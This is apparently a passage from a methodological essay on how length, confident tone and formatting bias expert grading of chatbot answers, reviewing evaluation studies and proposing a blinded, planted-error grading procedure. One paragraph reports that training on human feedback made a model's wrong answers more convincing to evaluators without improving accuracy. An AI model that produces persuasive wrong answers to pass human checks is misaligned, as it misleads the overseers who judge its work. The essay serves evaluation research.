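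Evidence on whether rubrics favor longer answers is mixed. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same 406 clinical scenarios. From concise to detailed, the median length roughly quadrupled for one model and tripled for the other, and both models' scores rose with length. Instructions about length can therefore change a rubric score, but this result doesn't show whether the extra text was useful. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, training a model to score well on rubrics made its answers more complete but less factually correct and less concise. Language models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained model, while those that judged without it preferred the original.

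Other studies found no automatic reward for length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but one family of models wrote more than twice as much as another and got almost the same average score (0.868 compared with 0.875). Even the longer answers averaged only about 520 characters, so this may not hold for page-long answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training a model on human-written health rubrics shortened its average answer from 683 tokens to 425. These results suggest that extra length helps when it meets more rubric items, and whether that is fair depends on whether users needed those items.

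According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional now reports a length-adjusted score. That may be sensible for a benchmark, but expert grades used to test whether adjusting for length improves a ranking shouldn't already be adjusted for length.

### A verdict with supporting marks

The most useful main grade for comparing two rankings is a pass/fail verdict on the whole answer. An answer fails if it contains a material error or omits something essential. An error is material if it could lead the user to a wrong decision or a wrong belief about what they asked. A dangerous statement in an unrequested paragraph also counts, because the user may act on it. Under this rule, a long answer doesn't fail for a trivial slip, and padding can't make up for a serious mistake.

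Before seeing any answer, the expert lists the few points that a correct answer must contain. The expert then checks each answer against the list, marks every false claim and its severity, and gives a verdict. The expert can use the list to find omissions, but must also mark false claims to catch errors that the list doesn't cover.

These marks also let the publisher recalculate the results as error counts. The publisher can calculate the share of true claims if it also counts all the claims in each answer. A language model can draft the list of claims for people to correct, as in *FActScore*. If Model A leads by every measure, its lead doesn't depend on the choice of unit. If the order changes, the publisher should report that but keep the type of verdict it chose in advance as the basis for the main result.

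### Omissions, refusals and other difficult cases

An answer can mislead even when all its claims are true. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. The expert's list should include central points like this missing one but leave out details that would merely be nice to have, because including them would make the verdict another reward for length.

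Refusals need their own category. *FActScore* leaves them out of a model's average, and ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies, while the older InstructGPT declined only 0.5%. Suppose one model refuses 20 of 100 prompts and answers 72 of the other 80 correctly, while another answers all 100 and gets 80 right. The first model is correct in 90% of its answers but on only 72% of the prompts. The publisher should report both figures and decide in advance which one will test the rankings. Experts should also note beforehand which prompts can't be answered as asked, because refusing such a prompt, like a request to predict next week's lottery numbers, is a correct response.

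Hedged claims should be graded as a sensible reader would understand them. For example, "The treaty was probably signed in 1848" is wrong if any reference book gives the date as 1846. But when the evidence is uncertain, a cautious statement is correct and a confident one may be wrong. Akyürek and colleagues put rubric items on handling uncertainty in their own category. A sentence so vague that no evidence could contradict it should earn no credit toward the essential points.

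Some claims are too obscure for an expert to check in the time available. When Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, 7 were errors inferred from a whole page, often because Wikipedia didn't mention something it should have if it were true. Another 3 were annotation mistakes, and in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong. Missing evidence is weak proof of an error, so the form needs a "could not determine" option. The way these claims are counted can also make the grades depend on length again, since a detailed answer is likely to contain more of them. Counting them all as false penalizes detail, but counting them all as true gives a model credit for inventing things that nobody can check, so the publisher should calculate the result both ways.

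Facts also go out of date, so an answer about tax rates or a drug warning may have been right when the model wrote it but wrong by the time an expert reads it. Experts should judge each answer by what was known on the day it was written, and record their source and its date. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, every rubric item that states a medical claim links to a specific version of the evidence and the passage that supports it. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for lacking such links, because without them it is hard to tell whether a "correct" answer follows current guidelines or the preferences of the physician who wrote the item.

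Finally, some prompts have no right answer. Experts have nothing to grade in a birthday poem, but advice on choosing a career may contain false statements about pay or qualifications. Someone who has not seen the answers should sort the prompts into those with a correct answer, those where only factual claims can be graded, and those with nothing to grade. Experts who sorted them after reading the answers might drop a prompt because one model had handled it badly. The publisher should report how many prompts it removed, because the study does not measure how the models rank on those.

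### Choosing prompts and matching them to specialists

The prompts should come from the leaderboard itself, because the ranking being tested is based on answers to those prompts. Chiang and colleagues used a language model to represent each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, then automatically grouped similar prompts into 600 topics, the largest of which made up only about 1% of the prompts. The choice of topics can greatly change the gap between two models. In samples of 30 prompts per topic, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b-chat 96.7% of the time on Python game programming but only 53.3% of the time on film recommendations.

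No panel of experts can cover 600 topics separately. The publisher can group them into fields that each need only one kind of specialist, then draw prompts at random within each field. Zheng and colleagues also labeled their cases by task, difficulty and whether the question came from a professional or a member of the public. The publisher could use the same labels to check whether a sample has too few difficult questions from the public, for example.

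A study of a leaderboard should include easy prompts in the same proportion as the leaderboard does, rather than select only difficult ones. Zheng and colleagues had experts grade answers from DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and removed cases where the rubric scores were above 50%. That keeps a benchmark hard, but it changes the mix of prompts and may put the models used for the selection at a disadvantage.

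A publisher may still want extra prompts from a field where mistakes are dangerous. It can include them if it weights the results back to the leaderboard's own mix:

weight = field's share of the leaderboard / field's share of the sample

If medical prompts make up 2% of the leaderboard and 20% of the sample, each medical prompt gets a weight of 0.1 and every other prompt gets about 1.2. Suppose Model A leads by 20 points on medical prompts and trails by 2 on the rest. A appears to lead by 2.4 points overall without weights, but trails by about 1.6 with them. If some fields have no graded prompts because the publisher couldn't find specialists, weighting cannot correct for their absence, and the result applies only to the fields that remain.

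Experts must be matched to questions by specialty as well as profession. A lawyer who knows contract law well may be unable to tell whether an answer about French inheritance is right. Akyürek and colleagues required a law degree for the legal tasks and a master's degree, a professional finance qualification or at least six years' experience for the financial ones. They also limited each expert to topics within their specialty, and encouraged experts to indicate the relevant jurisdiction in their questions because the correct answer to a legal question often depends on it.

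Real users often leave such details out. If the answer depends on the country and the prompt doesn't name one, the expert's list should require the model to ask or to state its assumption. Specialists should also be free to return prompts outside their competence. Some prompts need two specialists. For a question about the tax treatment of a medical device, an accountant can check the tax rules and a clinician can check what the device does.

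## How style sways expert graders

Experts who miss more errors in polished answers than in plain ones may put Models A and B in the wrong order, but a slight bias isn't enough to do that. Let d be the detection rate, here the share of a model's wrong answers that the experts mark as wrong, and suppose they never fail a correct answer. With A wrong on 16% of prompts and B on 22%, they will fail 0.16·d_A of A's answers and 0.22·d_B of B's. B comes out ahead if

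0.22·d_B < 0.16·d_A, which means d_B / d_A < 0.73

The experts therefore misrank the two models only if they catch B's errors less than 73% as often as A's. For example, if they catch 90% of A's errors, they would have to catch fewer than about 65% of B's.

Few studies measure these two rates. Some other studies tested members of the public, who may miss errors that a cardiologist would spot. In others, specialists said which answer they preferred, not whether it was correct. People often cite both kinds of study as evidence that experts misjudge correctness, but neither kind tested that.

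### Confident wording and the public

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. Five language models wrote how-to guides, news summaries and product descriptions. For some answers, the researchers told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic, and for others to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. For others still, they asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, marked whether each answer contained a factual error, without seeing the instructions. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

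| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | First figure divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.20 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 0.24 |

The researchers found errors in the assertive answers about twice as often as in the cautious ones. Part of the reason is that the cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be false. The crowdworkers found errors in the assertive answers less than a third as often as the researchers did. Complex language had little effect on whether the crowdworkers noticed errors.

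The last column is a rough guide to the detection rate. If Model A wrote like the models with no instruction and Model B like the assertive ones, crowdworkers would catch B's errors only 42% as often as A's, well below the 73% threshold. They would find errors in 3.4% of A's answers and 2.0% of B's, so B would win despite being less accurate.

These numbers are uncertain. The last column doesn't account for correct answers that the crowdworkers may have marked as wrong. The researchers' sample works out to about 60 answers for each instruction, so 12.5% and 24.6% probably represent about 6 and 14 wrong answers. The researchers were not specialists in the topics, and they knew what they were testing. They describe their checks as a useful estimate of the true error rates but concede that the checks are not strictly unbiased.

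The crowdworkers were in a hurry, too. They were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only £0.60 for checking two answers for several kinds of error. The median worker made more than £13 an hour, and so spent less than three minutes on each pair. An expert who had half an hour could check the answers much better.

Another result from the same study may carry over to experts more easily. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The swap made the answer irrelevant but didn't change whether its statements were true, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in these answers. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*, in which a general impression of something, good or bad, influences judgments of its separate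 qualities. A grader's general impression may therefore affect the correctness grade even when the form has a separate box for it.

### Longer explanations and misplaced trust

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied length and confidence separately. They showed 179 people a chatbot's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The same answer could have a long explanation, a short one or none, and could be worded to sound sure, somewhat sure or unsure. For one of the models, the long explanations had a median length of 115 words and the short ones 34. Without an explanation, the response was about 9 words long.

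Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when the wording was confident and when the explanation was longer. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the analysis favored there being no real difference between the two.

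People who thought they knew the topic hardly did better either. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right scored 0.600 on this measure, compared with 0.579 for the others, and there was no good evidence that the difference was real. This isn't evidence about people with real training, but it suggests that a publisher shouldn't match graders to prompts by asking them what they know about.

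Most of these people lacked specialist knowledge, and on the trivia questions they were told not to look anything up, so they had little to judge by except the text. Expert graders have both knowledge and sources. This study therefore shows how people judge when they can't check an answer, which also happens to experts when they run out of time or work outside their field.

### "Experts" without a specialty

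*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) seems to answer the question most directly, because it compared crowdworkers with "expert" judges on answers with deliberate errors. But the experts were educated generalists, 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and the 40 questions, such as how to deal with stress, needed no special expertise. The study therefore can't show how a doctor would grade a medical answer.

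GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each question. Some were correct, some contained minor errors, such as an invented name or a wrong number, and some contained major errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day. Others had correct facts but bad spelling or grammar. GPT-4 wrote each kind at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The judges saw two versions at a time and chose the better one or called a tie. In a second round, they compared accuracy, helpfulness and language separately.

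Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess that uses the same scale as the Bradley-Terry scores above and counts a tie as half a win. These are some of the experts' ratings:

| Version of the answer | Words | Overall | Accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1162 | 1180 |
| Correct | 50 | 1029 | 1040 |
| One minor factual error | 100 | 1137 | 1090 |
| One minor factual error | 50 | 964 | 898 |
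| About three minor factual errors | 100 | 1024 | 1044 |
| Correct facts, spelling mistakes | 100 | 1138 | 1121 |

Neither answer in the first two rows contained a factual error, so they should have tied on accuracy. Instead, the longer one led by 140 points, or an expected 69% of the wins. A long answer with one minor error also rated above the short correct answer on accuracy, and a long answer with about three minor errors rated level with it. Bad spelling lowered the accuracy rating by 59 points even though the facts were right, which looks like another halo effect.

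The experts were still far better than the crowdworkers at noticing major errors. Overall, they rated the long correct answer 270 points above the long one with several major errors, while the crowdworkers rated it only 66 points higher. With those gaps, the correct answer would be expected to win 83% of the time among experts and 59% among crowdworkers.

The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 possible comparisons in the first round, so some versions appeared in as few as 28. With so few comparisons, a 50-point lead could easily be chance, although a 140-point lead is harder to dismiss. The experts also spent only about two minutes on each comparison.

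The question graders were asked may have caused part of the length effect. A grader choosing the more accurate of two answers may reasonably favor the one that gives more correct information, but a grader marking each answer as correct or incorrect has less reason to do so. Wu and Aji's results therefore support grading answers one at a time, and they may overstate the bias in a study that already does this.

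### Clinicians choosing the answer they prefer

*MedArena* studies specialists but measures only their preferences. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had asked their own medical questions on the site and cast 1,571 votes. The answers they preferred were about 15% longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the others.

When the researchers added all the style features to the Bradley-Terry model at once, the picture changed:

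| Style feature | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 |

An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 1.9 times the odds of winning, and one with more lists had about two-thirds the odds. The 1,571 votes are too few to tell whether clinicians care less about length than the public does or just as much. The interval for the length coefficient includes both zero and 0.249, the coefficient that LMSYS found among the general public in 2024. *MedArena* therefore goes too far in concluding that length doesn't contribute much once the other features are in the model.

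The scores before and after style adjustment had a correlation of 0.96, which the researchers take as a sign that style hardly affects the ranking. But the top two models changed places in their full table of ratings. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from 1139 to 1093, while GPT-4o fell from 1119 to 1110. The intervals overlap widely, so neither model's lead is secure. A publisher that wants to know which model comes first can't rely on a high correlation across the whole table.

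Clinicians gave a written reason for 153 of the votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Many pairs may have contained two accurate answers, so these shares don't show that clinicians care more about detail than accuracy. Some of the reasons show careful checking. One clinician noticed that an answer relied on a reference that didn't exist, and another rejected both descriptions of a brain-tissue image and explained what the image showed.

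### Preferences set against the same clinicians' ratings

*Preferred, Not Safer* is larger, with 26,804 preference votes from at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. It is also more useful here because the clinicians scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness as well as choosing between them. Scores ran from −2 to +2, and a negative score meant a clinically meaningful failure. The paper's main conclusion is that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety.

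The individual votes tell a more favorable story. In about 5,200 comparisons, the researchers could set the vote beside the same clinician's scores for both answers:

| The preferred answer's score | Accuracy | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer's | 61.0% | 54.0% |
| Equal | 36.9% | 42.0% |
| Lower | 2.1% | 4.0% |

When clinicians scored the two answers differently on accuracy, they preferred the more accurate one 97% of the time. The paper emphasizes that in 39% of votes the clinician chose an answer that was no more accurate than its rival, but in nearly all of these the two answers tied on accuracy, so accuracy couldn't decide the vote.

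A second argument in the paper is based on how well different features predict the votes. The measure is McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features don't help and rises as the predictions improve. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551, while a group of "surface" features scored slightly higher, at 0.588. But this group included the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness as well as length, and a medical answer can be wrong because it is incomplete.

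The two groups of features also overlap heavily, since a model with all of them scored 0.731, far less than the sum of their separate scores, 0.551 and 0.588. Adding the surface features to accuracy and harmlessness therefore improves the fit by about 0.18, compared with about 0.14 for the reverse. This comparison doesn't establish that clinicians put style before safety.

The evidence about whole models is weaker still. A chart in the paper shows a correlation of −0.61 between preference and the rate of harmlessness failures, but the correlation across the 12 models in its main results table is about −0.06, or practically none. The models also faced different cases. Only some had to interpret electrocardiogram images, on which nearly 90% of answers failed. A model could therefore look unsafe because clinicians had given it harder cases.

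Style may still have biased the clinicians' accuracy scores. The same person chose the answer and scored it, so a clinician impressed by an answer's prose might have preferred it and also rated it accurate. The 97% figure would look the same if that happened often. Testing for this would have required accuracy scores from other clinicians, or answers with known errors.

### Specialists judging whether an answer is right

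In *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians marked an accuracy failure in 49.6% of the longer responses and 24.1% of the shorter ones, so they didn't pass long answers automatically. Longer answers have more chances to be wrong, and some of the difference may come from harder cases, since failures were also more common when the case description was long. But the study records only the errors that clinicians noticed. If they missed few errors in short answers and many in long ones, the true gap would be wider than the reported one.

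Programming allows a closer look because others can check whether an answer works. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. People preferred these to human-written answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. In the version published in 2024, participants preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time and overlooked the wrong information in 39% of cases. A publisher needs a figure like this rate of overlooked errors, but this one comes from only a dozen people.

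Training a model on human judgments can make its errors harder to find. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave evaluators 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers to reading and programming questions were correct. Training on human feedback did not make the model better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming ones. Developers train most leaderboard models on human preferences in some form, so expert graders are likely to see convincing wrong answers too.

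Specialists can follow wrong advice even on a task from their daily work. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in only about 20% of cases and the most experienced in about 45%. The suggestion was a category with no prose, so this isn't an effect of style, but a grader who reads the chatbot's answer before forming a view may also follow it when it is wrong.

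Estimating d_B / d_A would require giving specialists the same errors in plain and polished versions, which none of these studies did. The publisher will have to measure that ratio itself for any particular panel of experts.

### Too many claims in too little time

An expert's grades can favor long answers even if the expert doesn't prefer them. Suppose each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, and the expert has time to check eight random claims per answer. The expert fails the answer if any of the eight is false.

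| Claims in the answer | Answers with no false claim | Answers the expert passes | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85% | 85% | 100% |
| 24 | 62% | 85% | 39% |

The expert checks eight claims however long the answer is, so the two models get the same grade, even though one is right far more often under a strict standard. Longer answers are normally less likely to pass that standard, but here the unchecked claims cancel the effect of length completely. The ratio of the two detection rates is 0.39, lower than the ratio for the assertive answers among crowdworkers.

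Real specialists use their knowledge to choose which claims to check, rather than choosing at random. A pharmacist, for example, checks the dose first. This is one of the main ways knowledge helps, but the same arithmetic applies to any claims the specialist considers routine and skips.

Even professionals who volunteer are often pressed for time. On *MedArena*, clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds on a pair of answers. Based on median lengths, a typical pair has about 1,300 words, which takes most people around five minutes to read. Only about one vote in ten took longer than five and a half minutes. Most clinicians must have skimmed, unless they did much of their reading while the answers were still appearing on the screen. Bold text helps people who skim, which may be why it had the largest coefficient.

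### Tone as a clue to the truth

Trusting a confident speaker is often sensible, because people tend to sound sure when they know a subject and often say so when they are guessing. Another result from Steyvers and colleagues shows that this habit works as long as tone and accuracy go together. Language models assign internal probabilities to their answers, and these were a fairly good guide to which answers were right. When the researchers kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

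With the default explanations, people's ratings separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, scoring about 0.6 on the measure described above, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey. A grader who takes a confident tone as a sign of knowledge will be misled, most of all by models that sound sure of everything.

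People also rely more on such clues when they make less effort. In a 1984 experiment by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people with little at stake found a proposal more convincing when it came with more arguments, even weak ones. Those it would affect paid more attention to the quality of the arguments. Paid graders have little at stake in the two-hundredth answer of the week. Length can also sway scholars judging work in their own field. In a randomized trial by Goldberg and colleagues, cited by Steyvers and colleagues, longer peer reviews of scientific papers seemed more persuasive and informative although they contained no more information.

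### Outside the specialist's own field

The Dr. Fox lecture is the best-known demonstration that delivery can mislead professionals. In the early 1970s, Donald Naftulin and colleagues hired an actor, introduced him as Dr. Myron Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behavior, and had him lecture on game theory in medical education. The talk was warm, witty and deliberately full of contradictions and meaningless statements. The psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators in the audiences mostly rated it favorably.

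The audiences were highly educated, but not in game theory. They rated a lecture rather than marking its claims as true or false, and they had no plain version of the talk to compare it with. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence about how a mathematician grades mathematics. It is more relevant to a cardiologist who receives a question on kidney disease and feels close enough to the subject to answer it. Such an expert may not send the prompt back, because people need some knowledge of a field to notice what they don't know about it.

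### Where expertise helps

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues directly compared people with different levels of training. They asked them to rate short explanations of psychological findings, some sound and some circular. Half of the explanations also included a statement about the brain that was irrelevant to the argument. These statements made the circular explanations more satisfying to the public and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to neuroscience experts.

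The students had taken a course in the subject and knew its vocabulary, but irrelevant uses of that vocabulary still swayed them. A publisher who hires advanced students to save money may therefore get graders who recognize the terms in an answer but can't tell whether they support the conclusion.

How well graders catch an error also depends on what kind of error it is. Wu and Aji's generalists were good at rejecting absurd advice but poor at penalizing an invented name or a wrong number. A specialist will recognize more errors as absurd. A cardiologist doesn't need to look up a tenfold overdose of a common heart drug, but may have to look up the year of a trial or the exact threshold in a new guideline, just as a generalist would. Expertise should therefore help most with errors that conflict with things the specialist uses every day, and least with plausible but wrong details. As language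 models make fewer glaring mistakes, such details will probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

What a grading form asks can also change how people judge. Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality scores from two groups of crowdworkers, one of which also checked the answers for a list of specific errors. That group's scores followed the errors more closely for almost every type of error. This may be partly because the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, and kept the two consistent. But people who had to look for factual mistakes did seem to give them more weight, and that effect doesn't depend on the graders being amateurs.

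## A grading procedure that limits and measures the effect of style

No procedure makes experts immune to style. A study can remove some of the cues that sway them and make them check facts before they form an overall opinion, but it also has to measure how many errors they still miss. The grading itself goes in this order:

1. The study's staff hide the models' names.
2. They strip the formatting from every answer.
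3. They mark the separate claims in each answer.
4. The expert reads only the prompt and writes down the key facts that a correct answer needs.
5. The expert reads the answer and gives a verdict on each claim, with a source.
6. The form accepts no grade until a minimum time has passed, which depends on the answer's length.
7. The expert submits the correctness grade before giving any overall opinion.

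### Hiding which model wrote the answer

An expert who sees a famous name on an answer may grade it more leniently. The Scientist's *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige* describes a trial in which 119 journal reviewers read the same mock paper, and half of them saw two past presidents of their professional academy listed as its authors. The results suggested that hiding authors' names could reduce bias. The wider evidence is weaker. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled trials of blinding at medical journals and estimated an improvement in review quality of 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.36. Hiding names is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort.

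Experts may recognize a model even without its name. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested this with three specialists in oral and maxillofacial surgery. The specialists graded answers about oral cancer, some from models that could consult the German treatment guideline and some from the same models without it. The researchers deleted all citations, which would have revealed the use of the guideline, and then asked the specialists which answers had used it. The specialists guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Their grades also agreed closely, but this doesn't show that the grades were unbiased, because graders who share a bias will agree too.

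Other texts are harder to tell apart. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study in which health professionals recognized 73% of the messages written by GPT-3.5 and 50% of those written by doctors. The average is about 62%, not far above guessing.

Once all the grades are in, a publisher should run the same check by asking each expert which model wrote a sample of the answers. Asking earlier would encourage experts to look for clues. If the experts guess correctly, the publisher can't claim that the grading was blind, though the grades may not be biased. Vollmer and colleagues suspect that their specialists guessed correctly partly because they recognized answers that really were better grounded.

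*AI in the Hot Seat* went further and used a cover story, telling 30 evaluators that they were comparing twelve trainee cardiologists when seven of the twelve were language models. A publisher that recruits experts to grade chatbots can hardly use such a story.

### Stripping the formatting and leaving the words

Studies differ in how much formatting they remove. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, researchers gave all 90 answers the same font, spacing and heading style but kept their lists and headings. That isn't enough for this test, because lists and headings are among the features that style adjustment covers. In *Information Quality and Semantic Stability of AI Chatbot Responses*, a researcher removed emojis, asterisks, list marks and any mention of the chatbot's name, but otherwise left the wording unchanged.

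*Quality, transparency, and readability of artificial intelligence chatbot responses* gives a fuller list of things to remove, including links, citation marks and the symbols for headings, lists and emphasis. The researchers removed them only to calculate readability scores, and they turned tables into plain text with semicolons between the cells. A specialist could easily misread a table of drug doses in that form, so a person should rewrite such tables as sentences. Program code should keep its layout, because removing the indentation can break it.

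The answers still differ in length, tone and vocabulary. A language model could rewrite them all in one plain style, but it may change what they claim. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) gives instructions for rewriting peer-review comments so that nobody can tell whether a person or an AI wrote them. The instructions forbid hedging and aim for 12 to 25 words per sentence. The ban on hedging could change a chatbot's answer from "this drug may damage the liver" to "this drug damages the liver". A rewriter can also correct mistakes, such as a wrong date in Model B's answer, and the expert would then grade the corrected answer instead of the one Model B gave.

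Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that language models asked to change one feature of a text also change others, even when the instructions are careful. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors when the task was only to make a negative text positive or the reverse. Their remedy is to turn a positive text into a negative one, turn that back into a positive one, and compare the two rewrites, since both now have their typing errors corrected. The side effects cancel only if they are the same in both directions. That is doubtful for length, because models tend to drop claims when they shorten an answer and add claims when they lengthen it.

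A publisher can check rewrites, but doing so takes extra work. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used one language model to check whether each rewritten text still supported the correct answers, and a second model to repeat the check. This method can find lost information but not invented claims. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had six computer science students compare 500 answers with longer or warmer versions, with three students assigned to each pair. A publisher would need specialists to do the same for answers about medicine or law.

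Length can't be hidden without changing what the expert grades, because shortening an answer removes claims that may be wrong. For the main grades, experts should therefore see the original wording without its formatting. Rewriting is safer in the planted-error test described below, because the researchers know what each version should contain.

### Claims in context, and key facts first

Experts should see the claims highlighted within the whole answer rather than in a separate list. Highlighting makes it harder to skim the middle of a long answer, but a claim read out of context can mislead. For example, "Double the dose after a week" may be right for adults and wrong for children, and the expert can tell which group the answer means only from the sentence before it.

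The expert writes down the key facts before opening the answer because a wrong answer can sway even a specialist's judgment, as wrong suggestions did in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. That experiment didn't test whether writing down the facts first reduces this effect, so the benefit is an inference.

Vollmer and colleagues show how to prepare such a list. For each of 50 questions, two reviewers separately took the answer from the guideline, with chapter and recommendation numbers, and a senior consultant helped settle differences. They finished this before collecting any chatbot answers. A written reference can also make grading more consistent. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI asked contractors to compare reviews of faulty code. The contractors agreed with each other more when they had a description of the bug.

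An expert may treat the list as the only right answer and fail a good alternative. Experts should therefore be able to amend their lists after reading the responses, and the form should keep both versions so the publisher can see whether the amendments tend to help one model.

### Sources, time and the order of the questions

Experts should give a source when they accept an important claim as well as when they reject one. If only rejections need a source, accepting a claim is quicker, and a long answer gives experts more chances to take that shortcut. Sources also let another specialist check a verdict without starting again, though this is a practical argument for the rule and not experimental evidence. Experts may still stop at the first page that agrees with the answer. They should not look things up with a chatbot from the leaderboard.

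The minimum grading time should increase with the number of claims, so that experts check long answers as thoroughly as short ones. If the minimum is two minutes per answer plus 30 seconds per claim, an answer with 4 claims would take at least four minutes and one with 12 claims at least eight. A pilot can show whether those figures are realistic.

More time doesn't guarantee that experts find the errors. The contractors in the study by McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, and could run it and consult manuals. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than language models did, although the models also reported more bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues blame the contractors' short reviews first, then gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries, then the difficulty of the bugs.

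The form should ask for correctness first to guard against the halo effect. It should save that grade before showing the question about overall quality, and experts should not be able to go back and change it. This limits the effect of style but does not remove it, because an expert can still take a liking to an answer while reading it. The opinions on overall quality also let the publisher check whether experts prefer the longer of two answers that they graded as equally correct.

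### Planting the same error in two styles

Researchers have also used planted errors to test experts in other fields. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found only 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine on average.

Doctors also miss errors in text written by AI. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, 4 of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. They were answering messages rather than grading, so a careful grader should do better.

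The most useful precedent is a trial by Emerson and colleagues, which EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes. The researchers wrote two versions of a report on an invented clinical trial, identical except that the treatment made a difference in only one, and deliberately put the same errors in both. Among 210 reviewers for two orthopedic journals, those who read the positive version found 0.41 errors on average, and those who read the other found 0.85. The ratio is 0.48, well below the 0.73 at which Models A and B change places. The comparison doesn't measure style bias, because the versions differed in result rather than style, but it shows that something irrelevant to an error can halve the rate at which specialists find it.

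A publisher can use the same design with style in place of the trial's result:

1. Specialists select answers that they have confirmed are correct.
2. A writer or a language model turns each answer into a short, plain version and a long, confident one.
3. A specialist inserts the same mistake into both versions by hand and records the change.
4. Another specialist confirms that each version contains this mistake and no other.
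5. A computer gives each expert one version of each answer at random, mixed in with ordinary grading work.
6. The publisher compares how often experts mark the mistake in the two versions.

Every expert should see both styles but never both versions of the same answer. Inserting the mistake after the rewriting prevents the rewriter from correcting or softening it. Some answers should have no mistake, to show how often experts mark a correct answer wrong.

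Published prompts can help with the preparation. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) includes one for giving an answer a "positive and confident tone while keeping the factual content unchanged". *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) does the opposite, producing two answers in the same style that differ only in substance. This method can be used to make a correct version of each faulty answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses four kinds of error: a swapped name or other detail, a reversal of cause and effect, a crucial omission, and a reversed operator. It also rates how hard each error is for a general reader to spot, so a specialist would have to rate them again.

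The difference between the two detection rates combines the effects of length and tone. Separating them would also require a short, confident version and a long, plain one. A publisher that only wants to know whether the grades favor Model B doesn't need these extra versions.

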